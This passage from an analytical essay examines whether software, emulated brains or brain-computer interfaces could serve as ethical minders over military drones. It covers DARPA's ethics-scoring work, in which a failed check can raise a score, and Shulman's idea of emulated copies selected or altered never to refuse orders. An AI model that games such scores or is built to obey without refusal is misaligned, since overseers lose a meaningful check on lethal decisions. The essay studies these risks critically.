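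The danger is greater with weapons. Software that perfectly imitated one of the soldiers in the 2006 Iraq survey who wanted to treat every non-combatant as an insurgent would be a terrible minder. DARPA planned to copy only trusted experts, which helps, but somebody has to choose them, and a person's faults may not show in the scenarios that researchers use. One minder's bad judgement affects the attacks she reviews, but if an army put a copy of her in every drone, it would affect every drone attack.

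### The Chinese AI commander

Chinese researchers have gone further and tried to copy a human commander, according to Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* in the South China Morning Post. The program runs at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang. Its designers modelled it on human commanders, including their experience, ways of thinking, personality and weaknesses. EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander* adds that it has supreme command in large computer war games. BGR (2024) repeats the South China Morning Post's account, so it adds no independent support for the claims.

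Copying human weaknesses makes sense in a war game, because officers who practise against a commander that never gets impatient or clings to a bad plan would learn little about beating a real one. But a minder's job is to catch such mistakes, so it makes no sense for its software to copy them. Software is also limited by the experience of the people it imitates. In January 2026 China put two of its top generals under investigation, and War on the Rocks describes them as the last men at the top of its armed forces with substantial operational experience.

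China does not seem to intend the program to replace its officers. Chen writes that China forbids AI to lead its armed forces and keeps the program in the laboratory. A 2025 article quoted by War on the Rocks argues that only a human commander can bear the responsibility of war, a reason that would apply to any army.

### Measuring a machine's ethics

An army would need some way to test a machine's judgement before trusting it. DARPA (2024) awarded seven contracts for this under a programme called ASIMOV. The programme aims to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is, and how ready an autonomous weapon is to deal with it. It does not build weapons or write their software. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, admitted that "we don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". DARPA's *ASIMOV* page calls obeying the commander's intent "a key facet" of the work, so a machine might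 score well partly by being obedient.

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) breaks five broad principles, such as reliability, down into 135 things that a simulation can record, for example whether a drone detected a particular vehicle. Each gets a difficulty score from 0 to 100. DARPA funded the work, and two of the companies involved, Kitware and Duality, are also partners on ASIMOV, as Duality AI (2025) announced.

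A test's difficulty is the score of its lowest-scoring factor, because a success proves only that the software can handle the easiest part of the test. If a drone looks for a vehicle in very light rain, the difficulty is 20, even if the drone's height and the low sun would each score at least 50. This rule is cautious, but in this example "ethical difficulty" means how hard it is to see, so a test involving a child soldier in bright sunshine would count as easy.

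The scores also need careful reading, because a commander who looked only at them could prefer a run in which the software failed a check. In a worked example, the software passes every check on one run and scores 30. On the next run it fails the easiest check, which then drops out of the calculation, and its score rises to 50. The share of checks passed, a separate figure, falls to two-thirds.

Diller and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone with a simple program for finding targets such as mobile radars. They ran 215 versions of the scenario, varying the number of civilians and how close they stood. The drone was good at telling enemies from bystanders and usually completed its mission, but it often marked targets near civilians when it should have held back, even in the easy versions. The researchers conclude that nobody should use it where civilians are likely to be present.

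This was a basic program, so its failure is not evidence about the best software of 2026, but it does show why accuracy alone is a poor test. The drone detected the bystanders, but its program gave too little weight to their presence. Arkin's governor could have supplied the missing rule.

Arkin and colleagues propose a different scoring system, also funded by DARPA. A number shows how well the weapon obeys the law, with 0 for illegal and 1 for the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it. Letters record anything beyond the law, such as an active effort to reduce civilian harm. One of their concerns is whether there is an alternative to shooting a child soldier when the law allows it. This comes closer to the minder's job of holding back than the 2009 governor did. The system is still under development, and they report no scores for any weapon.

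*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tests language models by having them make decisions in a simulated military crisis. The benchmark covers legal risk, harm to civilians and regional bias, and checks whether a model avoids the worst choices, whatever it may "believe". That is a sensible standard for a machine that might advise a commander or act for one. Such tests are better at ruling a model out than at approving it, because a model that never bombs a hospital in the simulation might still do so in a situation the test didn't include.

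### Imitation and understanding

A common objection is that a machine which imitates moral judgement does not understand it. This can affect what the machine attacks. A soldier who knows why hospitals are protected will also spare a school gym full of stretchers, but software that relies on a list of hospitals will spare the gym only if it is on the list.

A good language model might well recognise that a gym is being used as a hospital, since it has learned from many descriptions of makeshift hospitals. The wounded would then be just as safe whether or not the model understood anything. Whether it acts for the right reasons is a separate question, and a less urgent one for them. An army needs to know how the model behaves in situations unlike those in its training and tests, because that is where it most needs a minder. A person's good judgement in familiar cases is some evidence of good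 judgement in unfamiliar ones, because we know roughly how people reason. Good performance by software is weaker evidence, and an enemy will look for cases in which the software fails.

Johnson (2023), in *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds*, argues that soldiers will tend to see human qualities in machines, especially when they feel threatened or isolated and their survival depends on the team. He argues that calling a machine "ethical" encourages this, and cites Arkin's claims as an example. Soldiers may then mistake speed and accuracy for good judgement, check the machine less carefully, and feel less responsible for what it does. They may even care more about a robot in their own unit than about a human enemy. Johnson cites an American defence task force that warned in 2012 that treating robots as moral reasoners distracts from writing proper rules for their use.

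Johnson does not want to ban humanlike machines, and he admits that the evidence linking them to accidents is anecdotal. Most of the research he relies on is civilian. In the simulated drone missions described earlier, people deferred to a humanlike robot only slightly more often than to a plain text box, so a human appearance may matter less than he fears.

Giving software human-like values could weaken human oversight. A group of American medics preferred software that shared their priorities, although nobody had shown them that it made better decisions. If an army gave a minder software that matched her judgement, she would probably find its proposals sensible and approve them. The software would also be likely to miss the same things she does, so she would be a weaker check on it than on a program whose proposals sometimes surprised her.

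## Emulated human brains as minders

Software that imitates a soldier's choices may fail in situations unlike those in which researchers tested her. Some scientists hope one day to copy the brain itself. A brain emulation would reproduce the workings of a particular brain on a computer, so an emulated soldier could in theory apply her judgement to situations nobody had planned for. No one has yet fully emulated even a worm's brain. Philosophers and computer scientists have already begun to ask what people might do with an emulated human, but few write more than a paragraph about weapons.

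### How to copy a brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a simulation as something that gives the same outputs as the original by whatever means, and an emulation as something that gives them by reproducing the causes inside the brain, at a chosen level of detail. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write just like the diarist, but if you ask about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up. An emulation would remember the event or report that it had no such memory. By this standard, the software that imitated medics' priorities in DARPA's triage experiments was a simulation.

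Making an emulation takes three steps.

1. Record. While the animal is alive, researchers measure the activity of as many of its neurons as they can. They also switch some neurons on or off to see how the others respond.
2. Map. They preserve the brain after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram, or connectome.
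3. Run. Programmers create a model of each neuron, connect the models according to the diagram and adjust them until their activity matches the recordings. They can then link the model to a real or simulated body and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

The second step destroys the brain, so with present methods the first emulated soldier would be a copy of someone who had died.

Electron microscopes show which neurons connect but reveal little about their chemistry, and scientists disagree about how much of that chemistry matters. Most current models leave out neuromodulators, the substances that adjust how whole groups of neurons behave. This could be a serious omission for a minder, because fear, calm and alertness depend partly on them. An emulation of a soldier that lacked neuromodulators might remember all her training but judge a frightened man differently than she would have.

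### From worm to mouse

On New Year's Day 2010, the engineer Giovanni Idili announced his resolution to simulate the whole brain of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons (Asterisk, *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains*). In 2026, The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* proposed the same worm as the test bed for "a first actual attempt" at building a brain model from its molecules and wiring. Researchers made progress in the meantime, but mostly in mapping the brain.

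| Animal | Neurons | What researchers have | Median forecast for an emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | About ten complete maps; recordings of roughly half the neurons at once; models that reproduce some behaviours | 2045 |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete maps of the adult brain; models that predict activity during feeding and grooming | Not asked |
| Mouse | 70 million | A map of one cubic millimetre of visual cortex; a model of 230,000 neurons | 2065 |
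| Human | 86 billion | A map of about one cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked | 2125 |

*What are memories made of?*, a survey of neuroscientists, found that the median respondent was 10% confident that someone would have emulated a human by 2075 and 90% confident by 2200. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May 2026, gives more optimistic estimates. It reports that scientists could emulate a fly or a young zebrafish in three to eight years and a human in "a few decades". These estimates come from people who work on emulation, and one of the institute's researchers helped write the 2025 report.

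Oddly, one group expects an emulated fly before 2035, while the other expects an emulated worm, a much simpler animal, around 2045. They may mean different things by "emulation". The survey was about recovering memories from preserved brains, so its respondents may have required more of an emulation than feeding and grooming like a fly. An emulated human minder would have to meet the stricter standard, because she would need to remember the law and her training.

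Money and methods are both obstacles to emulating a human brain. According to the McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, hundreds of scientists took six years to map the fly's brain, and mapping the mouse's will take another 10 to 15. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that photographing a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and correcting the tracing of its neurons by hand $7–21 billion. Better software has since made the correction much cheaper. Recording neurons' activity is harder to improve. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and physics may prevent it in mammals. In that case, researchers would have to infer what most human neurons do from their shape, connections and chemistry.

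### What an emulated minder could do

The case for an emulated minder is mostly an inference from general work on emulation. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018) spends a paragraph on military use, warning that a weapon with human intelligence and no need for sleep would make wars bloodier and more secretive. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) discusses armies of copies, but focuses on political power rather than targeting. Neither paper proposes putting an emulated soldier in a drone to approve its attacks. In *Robot Soldiers Will Be a Reality*, the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno writes that emerging brain science could take humans out of the decision loop altogether.

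An emulated minder's first advantage would be human judgement. A faithful emulation of a soldier would reason as she did, so her past decisions would be some evidence of how it would act in unfamiliar situations. It could even spare a lawful target out of pity. It would also copy her faults, including any tendency to defer to machines.

It could also sit inside the robot, where a jammer could not cut it off, and it could think fast. Suppose it ran at 1,000 times human speed, an illustrative figure that nobody has come near:

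20 seconds of thought / 1,000 = 0.02 seconds = 20 milliseconds

An emulated brain running 1,000 times faster than a human one could do 20 seconds of thinking in 20 milliseconds. In that time a car at 60 km/h travels about 33 centimetres, compared with 333 metres while a human did the same thinking. The 27 seconds that a ship's crew might have against a fast missile would feel to the emulation like seven and a half hours. It could give each of 1,000 recommended targets ten minutes of thought and finish the list in ten minutes, whereas a human reviewer would need 21 working shifts.

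An emulation that thinks faster would not receive information any faster. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second would show it a new picture about every 33 seconds of its own time. During its 20 seconds of thought, it would probably see a single still image, which would not show whether a man with one arm in the air is surrendering or throwing a grenade. To find out, it would have to wait for more pictures, as a human would. If it asked headquarters for a new satellite photograph and the answer took ten minutes, the wait would feel like a week. Extra speed would therefore help most when the evidence was already in the file and a human had no time to read it. The old satellite pictures of the school in Minab would have been evidence of that kind if the system had shown them to the reviewer.

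Size is the other difficulty. The Allen Institute thinks a human emulation would need something like an entire data centre, and a rough calculation supports this. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified model of a mouse neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would fill 4,500 to 9,000 of the highest-memory chips they mention, and simplified neurons may not be good enough. Models the size of a mammal's brain already strain computers at normal speed, and running them a thousand times faster would require a thousand times as many calculations per second.

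Until computers shrink enormously, an emulated minder would have to stay in a building and communicate with its robot by radio. Jamming would cut that link, as it does for human pilots. The link to a Ukrainian drone adds a delay of two to three seconds, so being able to think in 20 milliseconds would be almost no help in a chase. An emulated minder would be better suited to reviewing target lists at headquarters.

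An army might not want an emulation by the time one could fit inside a drone. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that emulations will probably never compete with purpose-built AI at mental work and are not obviously more trustworthy. The first claim is plausible for tasks like recognising tanks. An army might still want an emulation to show restraint or take responsibility for an attack, but it could do so only if it were something like the person it copies.

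### A captured copy

A drone with an emulated minder on board could crash in a field and fall into enemy hands, minder included.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that the danger of emulation depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They think emulation is comparatively safe if owners can protect their computers from people stealing computing time, but more likely to upset the balance between states if such theft is easy.

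Stealing a minder would be worse in some ways than stealing the computer it runs on. A human prisoner can refuse to talk, and interrogators cannot copy him. Someone who stole an emulation could restart it from the same saved state whenever it refused to answer, then try a different approach with no memory of the earlier attempts on its part. The thief could also alter it, or run thousands of copies and keep those that cooperated. Shulman expects stronger incentives to pirate emulations than any software today, because emulations could do most kinds of paid work.

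Encryption and a self-destruct switch would help, as the PIN code on some Ukrainian drones does now. But the robot has to decrypt the emulation to run it, and a fault could disable the switch. An army could avoid capture of the emulation by keeping it at home, but then the robot would need the radio link again.

Eckersley and Sandberg also think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. But the slow emulations that would be safest for the world would also give armies the least advantage over human minders.

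### Copies that would not refuse

One reason to keep human minders is that some of them might refuse to take part in a massacre. Shulman suggests that an army of emulations could lack this protection even if each one reasoned like a human.

He starts from the fact that software is easy to copy, save and delete. An employer could save an emulation when it was rested and alert, make a copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. No copy would grow bored after hundreds of correct recommendations, the way human minders do. But a copy could learn from a strike that went wrong only if somebody kept it running long enough to find out the result.

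The arrangement works only if the copies accept deletion. Shulman thinks employers would select people who would accept it, and some people already hold views that would lead them to do so. He gives the example of a soldier willing to die for her country, who might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. Employers could test copies in staged situations, inspect their software for signs of disloyalty, and replace each copy before experience changed its values. Competition would favour groups of such copies, which Shulman calls superorganisms. A government could use them to staff "an ideologically uniform military, bureaucracy, and police force".

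Superorganisms might also be harder to deter. In Shulman's example, two powers have weapons of mass destruction, and whichever strikes first will destroy the other but lose 90% of its own population in the retaliation. Ordinary people would see that loss as a catastrophe, but for a superorganism it would be no worse than routine deletion, because it could replace its losses with new hardware.

The economist Robin Hanson, who has written about emulations since the 1990s, is not convinced. In *Shulman On Superorgs* he replies that a team or a firm usually shares values more closely than a nation does, and that keeping values uniform across a very large group may be expensive. He adds that using only short-lived copies of one mind would make it hard to combine what different copies had learned. Ordinary contracts could achieve most of the same result, since a person can agree before copying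 to the terms on which each copy will live and end.

Hanson's objections are strong against a single group taking over the world, but weaker for an army, which does not need so large a superorganism. He accepts that workers doing the same range of tasks would probably all be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and that they would find it easier to agree on values. If a thousand minders of a drone fleet were copies of one person, the chance that any of them would refuse an order would be roughly the chance that one person would. If that person would refuse, the whole fleet might stop at once. A general who knew this would have a strong reason to copy someone who would obey.

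Shulman also suggests a peaceful use for these loyal copies. Two hostile states could send joint teams of them to inspect each other for forbidden weapons, and reset the teams regularly so that they took no secrets home. Such teams might help rivals check compliance with an agreement on autonomous weapons, though each side would have to trust the computer that ran them.

### Whom to copy

Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy consider who should be emulated first, though not specifically for military use. They want volunteers aged 21 to 65 with no brain injury, no conviction for violence and none of the psychiatric diagnoses they list. Volunteers should also be compassionate and fairly averse to conflict. Candidates would live with the researchers for as long as the project could manage, partly to give them time to change their minds.

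Some of these qualities would suit a minder whose job is restraint, but an army choosing for itself would probably put more weight on obedience and willingness to fire. Even if the donor were well chosen, engineers might alter the copy until it was no longer the same person. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises a 2019 workshop at which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn asked what would happen if giving up part of an emulation's humanity brought some other advantage. A commander might think pity, or the fear of killing a child, worth giving up. The software would still carry the donor's name, and officials could still tell the public that it had her judgement.

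### Whether the minder is a conscript

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 specialists, who considered brain simulations the kind of computer system most likely to be capable of experience. The sample probably over-represents people who take the idea seriously. According to *Biostasis*, a review of research on preserving people for possible revival, the main disagreement is whether reproducing the brain's computations would be enough for experience, or whether the hardware would need to have the same causal interactions as a living brain, which an ordinary computer might not provide.

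In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) considers the moral status of emulated animals uncertain and proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people treat them. If the analogy extends to people, an army should treat an emulated soldier as it must treat the original soldier, at least until someone shows that the emulation feels nothing.

If an emulated brain is a person, it would be hard to use one as a minder at all. Robots are attractive partly because they spare soldiers, and putting an emulated person inside the robot would endanger that person instead.

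Whether the emulation is a volunteer depends on what counts as its consent. Feygin and colleagues ask whether it is bound by a contract that only the original signed. One could argue that it is, because it remembers signing and at first has the same reasons for agreeing. But a human volunteer has a date when her service ends and a life outside the army to return to. An emulation that cannot leave when it changes its mind is closer to a conscript, and perhaps to a slave, whatever the original agreed to.

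Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, describe how badly such a being might fare. They imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds in 2080 from scans of thousands of volunteers. To make her safe, engineers deceive her about whether she is in the real world, erase her memories, frighten her out of unwelcome thoughts and delete copies that behave badly. The company eventually sells special editions of her to armies. Bradley and Saad count ten kinds of wrong in the story, including wrongful creation, destruction, confinement and exploitation. They do not claim that the story is a prediction, or that making an emulation safe must involve wronging it.

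Armies already confine recruits to barracks, mislead them in exercises and try to change their values, but a recruit keeps her memories, and her trainers cannot rewrite her mind when persuasion fails. Engineers' power to rewrite an emulation also undermines its consent, because they could adjust it until it says it is happy to serve.

Kindness between missions would not make up for the harm either. Bradley and Saad borrow a comparison from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who points out that supporting a colleague's pay rise does not entitle you to punch her in the nose.

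People disagree more about deletion. Shulman cites a survey in which slightly more than a third of philosophers leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought she dies. He notes that the question did not cover two copies that exist side by side. If a new copy reviewed each of the 1,000 targets and was then deleted, philosophers could not say whether the army had ended 1,000 lives or none. Bradley and Saad hold that destroying a person usually wrongs her, and that a company can hardly claim self-defence when it deletes a dangerous being that it created.

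### Punishing an emulation

Sparrow's argument about responsibility relies on the claim that nobody can punish a machine. An emulated person might be an exception, because it could fear confinement, feel guilt and give its reasons in court.

Punishing an emulated minder would raise strange but serious practical problems. The copy that approved the attack might no longer exist, and a copy saved the day before would have done nothing, although it would probably have made the same choice. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience a ten-year sentence in under four days, so a court would have to decide whether to measure the sentence in the emulation's time or in calendar time. Engineers who trained the emulation never to refuse would also share the blame, perhaps most of it, and the more thoroughly the army had made the emulation obedient, the less fair it would be to punish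 it for obeying.

If the emulation is not a person, the army wrongs nobody by copying or deleting it, but the emulation also cannot be put on trial. The responsibility gap would be the same as for any other machine, and a critic like Asaro could still say that no human had decided to kill. However, if tests had shown that the copy was faithful, a commander who knew how the original soldier behaved under fire could predict the emulation's conduct better than that of unfamiliar software. That would make it fairer to hold her responsible for launching it.

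An army unsure whether its emulations were people would be tempted to delete them like equipment yet blame them like people. A law could prevent this by making a human officer responsible for every attack an emulation approves. The emulation could then advise the officer but not take over that responsibility.

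## Brain-computer interfaces that help humans keep up

Nobody can yet build an emulated minder that thinks a thousand times faster than a living one, but brain-computer interfaces already exist. An interface speeds up communication from the minder's brain, and perhaps to it, though she still thinks at her normal speed. She could send a command to a weapon without moving her hand, and might one day receive a warning without looking at a screen.

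### Reading the brain and writing to it

A worn brain-computer interface uses electrodes on the scalp to pick up the combined electrical activity of neurons, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). According to *The Future Interface of Neurotechnologies, Security and Drone Warfare* (Jolivet, 2025), a worn device averages the activity of millions to billions of cells, and the skull and hair degrade the signal further. EEG can show that the wearer is drowsy or has noticed something, but it gives only a crude idea of what she intends to do.

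Implants get much closer to the neurons. A surgeon places electrodes on or in the surface of the brain, often near the area that controls the hand. The patient imagines a movement many times while a computer records which neurons fire, and software learns to infer the intended movement from the pattern. With some newer devices, doctors avoid open surgery by sliding the electrodes through a blood vessel until they lie close to the brain, as Mantellassi and Madziwa (2025) describe in *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain*, a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute.

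Implants wear out. Binnendijk, Marler and Bartels (2020), in *Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, say most sensors last two to five years because electrodes corrode and the brain scars around them. Neurons also shift relative to the electrodes, so engineers have to recalibrate the software regularly.

Brain implants can send out far more data than software can turn into commands. In 2019 a team led by Brown University presented tiny implants that could send up to 10 megabits a second out of the brain, most of it raw recording. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, said in 2024 that its first patient could steer a cursor at 8 bits a second, compared with about 10 for its own engineers using a mouse. Implants have probably improved since then, but it is hard to outperform a healthy hand.

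Writing to the brain is harder than reading from it. Electric currents, magnetic fields and ultrasound can all make a region of the brain more active, but nobody knows how neurons encode the information they exchange, so the extra activity does not convey a message. Jolivet calls writing meaningful information to the brain a distant prospect. People can, however, learn to interpret simple artificial sensations, much as they learn Morse code. In one experiment that Binnendijk and colleagues describe, a person with an implant received navigation information from a simulated light aircraft as small electrical stimulations.

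### Spotting targets and steering drones

An EEG shows a small rise in voltage, called the P300, about 0.3 seconds after a person sees something she has been looking for. Because she does not have to press anything, a computer can show her several pictures a second and mark the ones that produced the response.

DARPA built a warning system for soldiers on watch that uses this brain response. A wide-angle camera and software picked out possible threats, and a soldier wearing an EEG cap looked at the pictures. DARPA reported in 2012 that the camera and software alone raised 810 false alarms an hour. Adding the soldier's brain responses cut the number to five, and the system still recognised 91% of the targets.

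That is an impressive example of a human catching a machine's mistakes, although the figures are DARPA's own and come from trials, not combat. The system still missed about one target in eleven. The P300 shows only that something caught the viewer's attention. If she briefly mistakes a rolled carpet for a rocket launcher, her brain may respond as it would to the real thing, and the response doesn't show whether the man carrying it is trying to surrender. At five pictures a second, she could look at 1,000 recommended targets in three minutes and 20 seconds, which would be a far worse review than the 20 seconds per person reported from Gaza. The method suits searches whose results somebody will then examine properly.

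Researchers have also used interfaces to steer aircraft. Binnendijk and colleagues describe a paralysed woman who flew a simulator through an implant, an inexpensive wearable system that controlled small drones, and a laboratory where one user could direct a swarm. In a more recent experiment by Matthew Willsey and colleagues (2025), which Jolivet cites, a paralysed man with an implant flew a virtual quadcopter through rings by imagining finger movements. In separate tests, he took an average of 1.58 seconds to move virtual fingers to their targets.

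Few healthy soldiers would accept brain surgery to get a brain-computer interface, and in 2018 DARPA began the Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology (N3) programme to develop a portable, nonsurgical one for able-bodied service members. The target was a device that could read from and write to at least 16 points in the brain at once, with a delay of no more than 50 milliseconds. Freethink's *Brain-computer interfaces could let soldiers control weapons with their thoughts* reports that the programme aims to have such devices ready for national security uses by 2050. There seems to be no public report of a complete N3 system working in a person.

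### How much time a neural command saves

Suppose a pilot has decided to stop an attack and her finger is already on the button. The signal takes about 0.02 seconds to travel from her brain to her hand, and the muscles need roughly another 0.1 seconds to tense and push. If she first has to move her hand to the button, that might add 0.5 seconds. Now suppose an interface passes on her command in 0.05 seconds, which is DARPA's target:

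finger on the button: 0.02 + 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.07 seconds saved

hand elsewhere: 0.02 + 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.57 seconds saved

These figures are rough, but doubling them would not change the result much. The table compares the time saved with the time a minder needs or has in some of the earlier cases.

| Task | Time | Saved, finger on the button | Saved, hand elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check of one recommended target | 20 seconds | 0.4% | 2.9% |
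| Careful review of one target | 10 minutes | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Ship's crew responding to a fast missile | 27 seconds | 0.3% | 2.1% |

The time a brain-computer interface saves matters most when the minder has already decided what to do. If a child runs towards a car that a missile is about to hit, an extra half second might be enough to steer the missile away. But a minder who doesn't yet know whether the man on the screen is a fighter gains almost nothing, because identifying him is the slow part.

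Current interfaces do not save even this much time. Willsey's volunteer, who cannot move his hands, needed more than a second and a half for movements that a healthy person makes in less. This is a great achievement for him, but it is not a reason to give an implant to a pilot with working hands.

An interface might save more time by sending information to the brain. Reading a warning takes a second or two, but working through a list of targets takes much longer, so a pilot who knew what was on the list without reading it could act sooner. Jolivet thinks this kind of writing to the brain is distant. Even if it worked, the pilot would still have to judge the information. Noll argued in *Weaponising Neurotechnology* (2014) that a review thorough enough to apply the law of war would use up the time that such weapons are designed to save.

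### The case for connecting the human

In the RAND report, Binnendijk and colleagues make the best-known argument that interfaces could keep humans in charge. They expect soldiers to handle more information, decide faster and oversee more robots as armies use more AI. Some American and Chinese scholars think war may eventually move too fast for human decision-making. If so, Binnendijk and colleagues write, interfaces may be "the only way to have humans remain effectively engaged in decisionmaking in war".

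In July 2018 the researchers invited technical and military experts to play through two missions in a city, clearing a building and responding to an ambush, with a choice of imaginary brain interfaces. The players often chose to use them, especially for making decisions with a machine and for controlling systems directly. But many of those with military experience said that the shooter should still be a human with a rifle, because the job needed judgement and accountability. Giving the enemy automated weapons in the game raised doubts about whether the interfaces could overcome the limits on how fast humans make decisions.

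A game like this shows what experts would want from an interface that works as described, but not whether such an interface will work. The players said each device's value would depend on its reliability in combat.

Nørgaard and Linden-Vørnle (2021), in *Cyborgs, Neuroweapons, and Network Command*, are more hopeful. They argue that neurotechnology can help armies use AI in robotic weapons while keeping a human operator in the loop to apply legal and ethical judgement, which would close the responsibility gap. They say this also requires a collaborative form of command across the network and ethical rules for "cyborgs", meaning people joined to machines. So even on their account, an interface alone does not secure human control, because the operator also needs authority and enough time to exercise it.

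A faster interface could easily leave a minder less time to think. Mantellassi and Madziwa warn that quicker exchanges between people and AI might do this by speeding up decisions further. If an interface saved a minder two seconds, she could use them to look at the target again, or her commander could shorten the review by the same amount.

*Human Augmentation and Nuclear Risk* (Favaro and Schwarz, 2022) begins with a case in which a person's doubts mattered more than his speed. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American nuclear missiles and labelled the alert highly reliable. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would hardly have begun with so few missiles. A faster link to the warning system would have brought him the same wrong information sooner. Knowing something the system did not take into account helped him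 judge the alert correctly.

### One pilot and five drones

The sharpest criticism of the idea concerns fighter pilots. Several air forces plan to fly armed drones, called loyal wingmen, beside a jet with a human pilot. The pilot would supervise the drones rather than steer them. She might tell them at the start to fly in a certain direction and search for certain objects, then take over if necessary. As US Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall envisaged up to five drones for each jet and compared the pilot to a quarterback, who calls the plays in American football. One of the most advanced of these drones, the Kratos Valkyrie, can reportedly carry two small bombs.

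In *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, Enemark (2025) sees a moral advantage in keeping the supervising pilot nearby. A short link is harder to jam and avoids the few seconds' delay of a satellite connection between continents, so the pilot has longer to stop a strike if a civilian appears. A brain-computer interface might add to this time, because a brain can react faster than a hand, but by the calculation above it would add at most about half a second. Nearly all of the benefit therefore comes from the pilot being nearby.

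The fan-out formula shows how little an interface would do for her workload. If each drone needs 20 seconds of attention after every 80 seconds alone, she can supervise five:

(80 + 20) / 20 = 5

Saving 0.57 seconds on each visit raises the limit to 5.1 drones. If a visit involved ten commands and the operator saved that much on each, the limit would rise to 6.6. An interface therefore helps more when drones need many small instructions than when they need one difficult decision, such as whether to attack a target.

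A pilot fighting for her life may not have time to manage her drones. One response is to detect when she is overloaded. According to a news report that Enemark cites, helmet sensors in the British-led Tempest fighter would monitor the pilot's brain signals, and the AI could take over if she became overwhelmed or lost consciousness. That is sensible for flying, since it could save her life. But if the helmet shows that the minder can no longer keep up, the drones should stop attacking until she can.

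There is a similar reason to use brain signals to stop attacks but not to start them. Software that reads a pilot's commands correctly 99% of the time would get about one wrong in a mission with 100 commands. With a false "stop", the air force loses a target, but a false "attack" may kill someone nobody meant to kill, and a court would then have to decide what the pilot intended.

Enemark thinks the possible benefit to civilians does not justify the risks to pilots who are captured and to the control that the interface is supposed to protect.

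### The captured pilot

Capture normally protects a soldier from attack. Enemark imagines a captured pilot with an implant that still connects her to an armed drone nearby. Her captors cannot see whether she is sending it commands, so they might reasonably regard her as a continuing threat and kill her or cut the device out. If they knew that some pilots had implants, they might treat every captured pilot the same way.

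The legal part of this argument is weaker than the practical part. A prisoner, like a fighter who is surrendering, stays protected unless she commits a hostile act or tries to escape. Merely being able to commit a hostile act does not remove that protection. Prisoners have always been able to hide a grenade or a radio, and captors are legally expected to search them, not shoot them. But frightened soldiers may not reason like this, particularly if they have just watched a drone destroy their vehicles.

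Captors could jam the signal, and Enemark limits the danger to cases where the enemy cannot do so. But a patrol may not have a jammer, and a jammer that works against ordinary drones may not cover the frequency of an unknown implant. The captors would also have no easy way to check that the jamming had worked.

A device that the captors can take off would be a better answer. Enemark accepts that worn interfaces do not carry this risk, since removing the helmet ends the connection. An implant can work in much the same way. A cochlear implant, which helps deaf people hear, gets its power and signal from a unit worn on the head and stops working when the wearer removes it. A small implant would in any case struggle to reach a drone several kilometres away without a stronger transmitter in the helmet or the jet. If air forces built all implants to depend on an outside unit, and told their enemies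 so, a captor could disarm a pilot in seconds.

The obstacle may be the air force's own interests. A pilot who has been shot down and is hiding from the enemy would want to call on her drones, so the air force has a reason to keep her connected to them after she loses her aircraft. It could do this with an ordinary hand-held radio, which captors know how to recognise and confiscate. The rule would have to be that nothing inside a pilot's body can command a weapon on its own. I think this rule would mostly answer Enemark's first objection, though some captors may still not believe that it is being followed.

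### Feeling at one with the machine

His other objection would apply to worn devices as well as implants. A two-way interface would send the AI's output straight into the pilot's brain rather than through a screen or voice. She might then stop experiencing it as advice from a machine and start to feel "at one" with the AI. At that point, Enemark argues, the idea of overriding it would no longer make sense to her. She would still legally be in control, but she would have no independent view with which to correct the drones.

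Mantellassi and Madziwa also note that people might be unable to tell a machine's input from their own thoughts. That would be worse than ordinary automation bias, because a minder who trusts a screen too much can be trained to doubt it, but she wouldn't know to doubt an AI's conclusion that she mistook for her own.

Nobody seems to have tested whether an interface makes people less able to override an AI, and present technology could hardly have this effect. A user who has learned to read an electrical stimulation as "turn left" notices and interprets it much as she would a tap on the shoulder, and she can ignore it. Enemark's scenario needs the machine to deliver something like a finished judgement, and Jolivet sees no reason to expect that the problem of the neural code will be solved soon.

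Some indirect evidence suggests that people can come to feel an implant is part of them. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues (2019) interviewed six epilepsy patients whose implants read their brain activity and warned them when a seizure was likely. One felt the device had become part of who she was. Others did not feel this, and one found the device alienating. The warnings reached the patients through a hand-held unit, so even the patient who felt closest to her device could tell what it was advising. The study shows that people can have the feeling Enemark describes, but not that it stops them from disagreeing with a machine.

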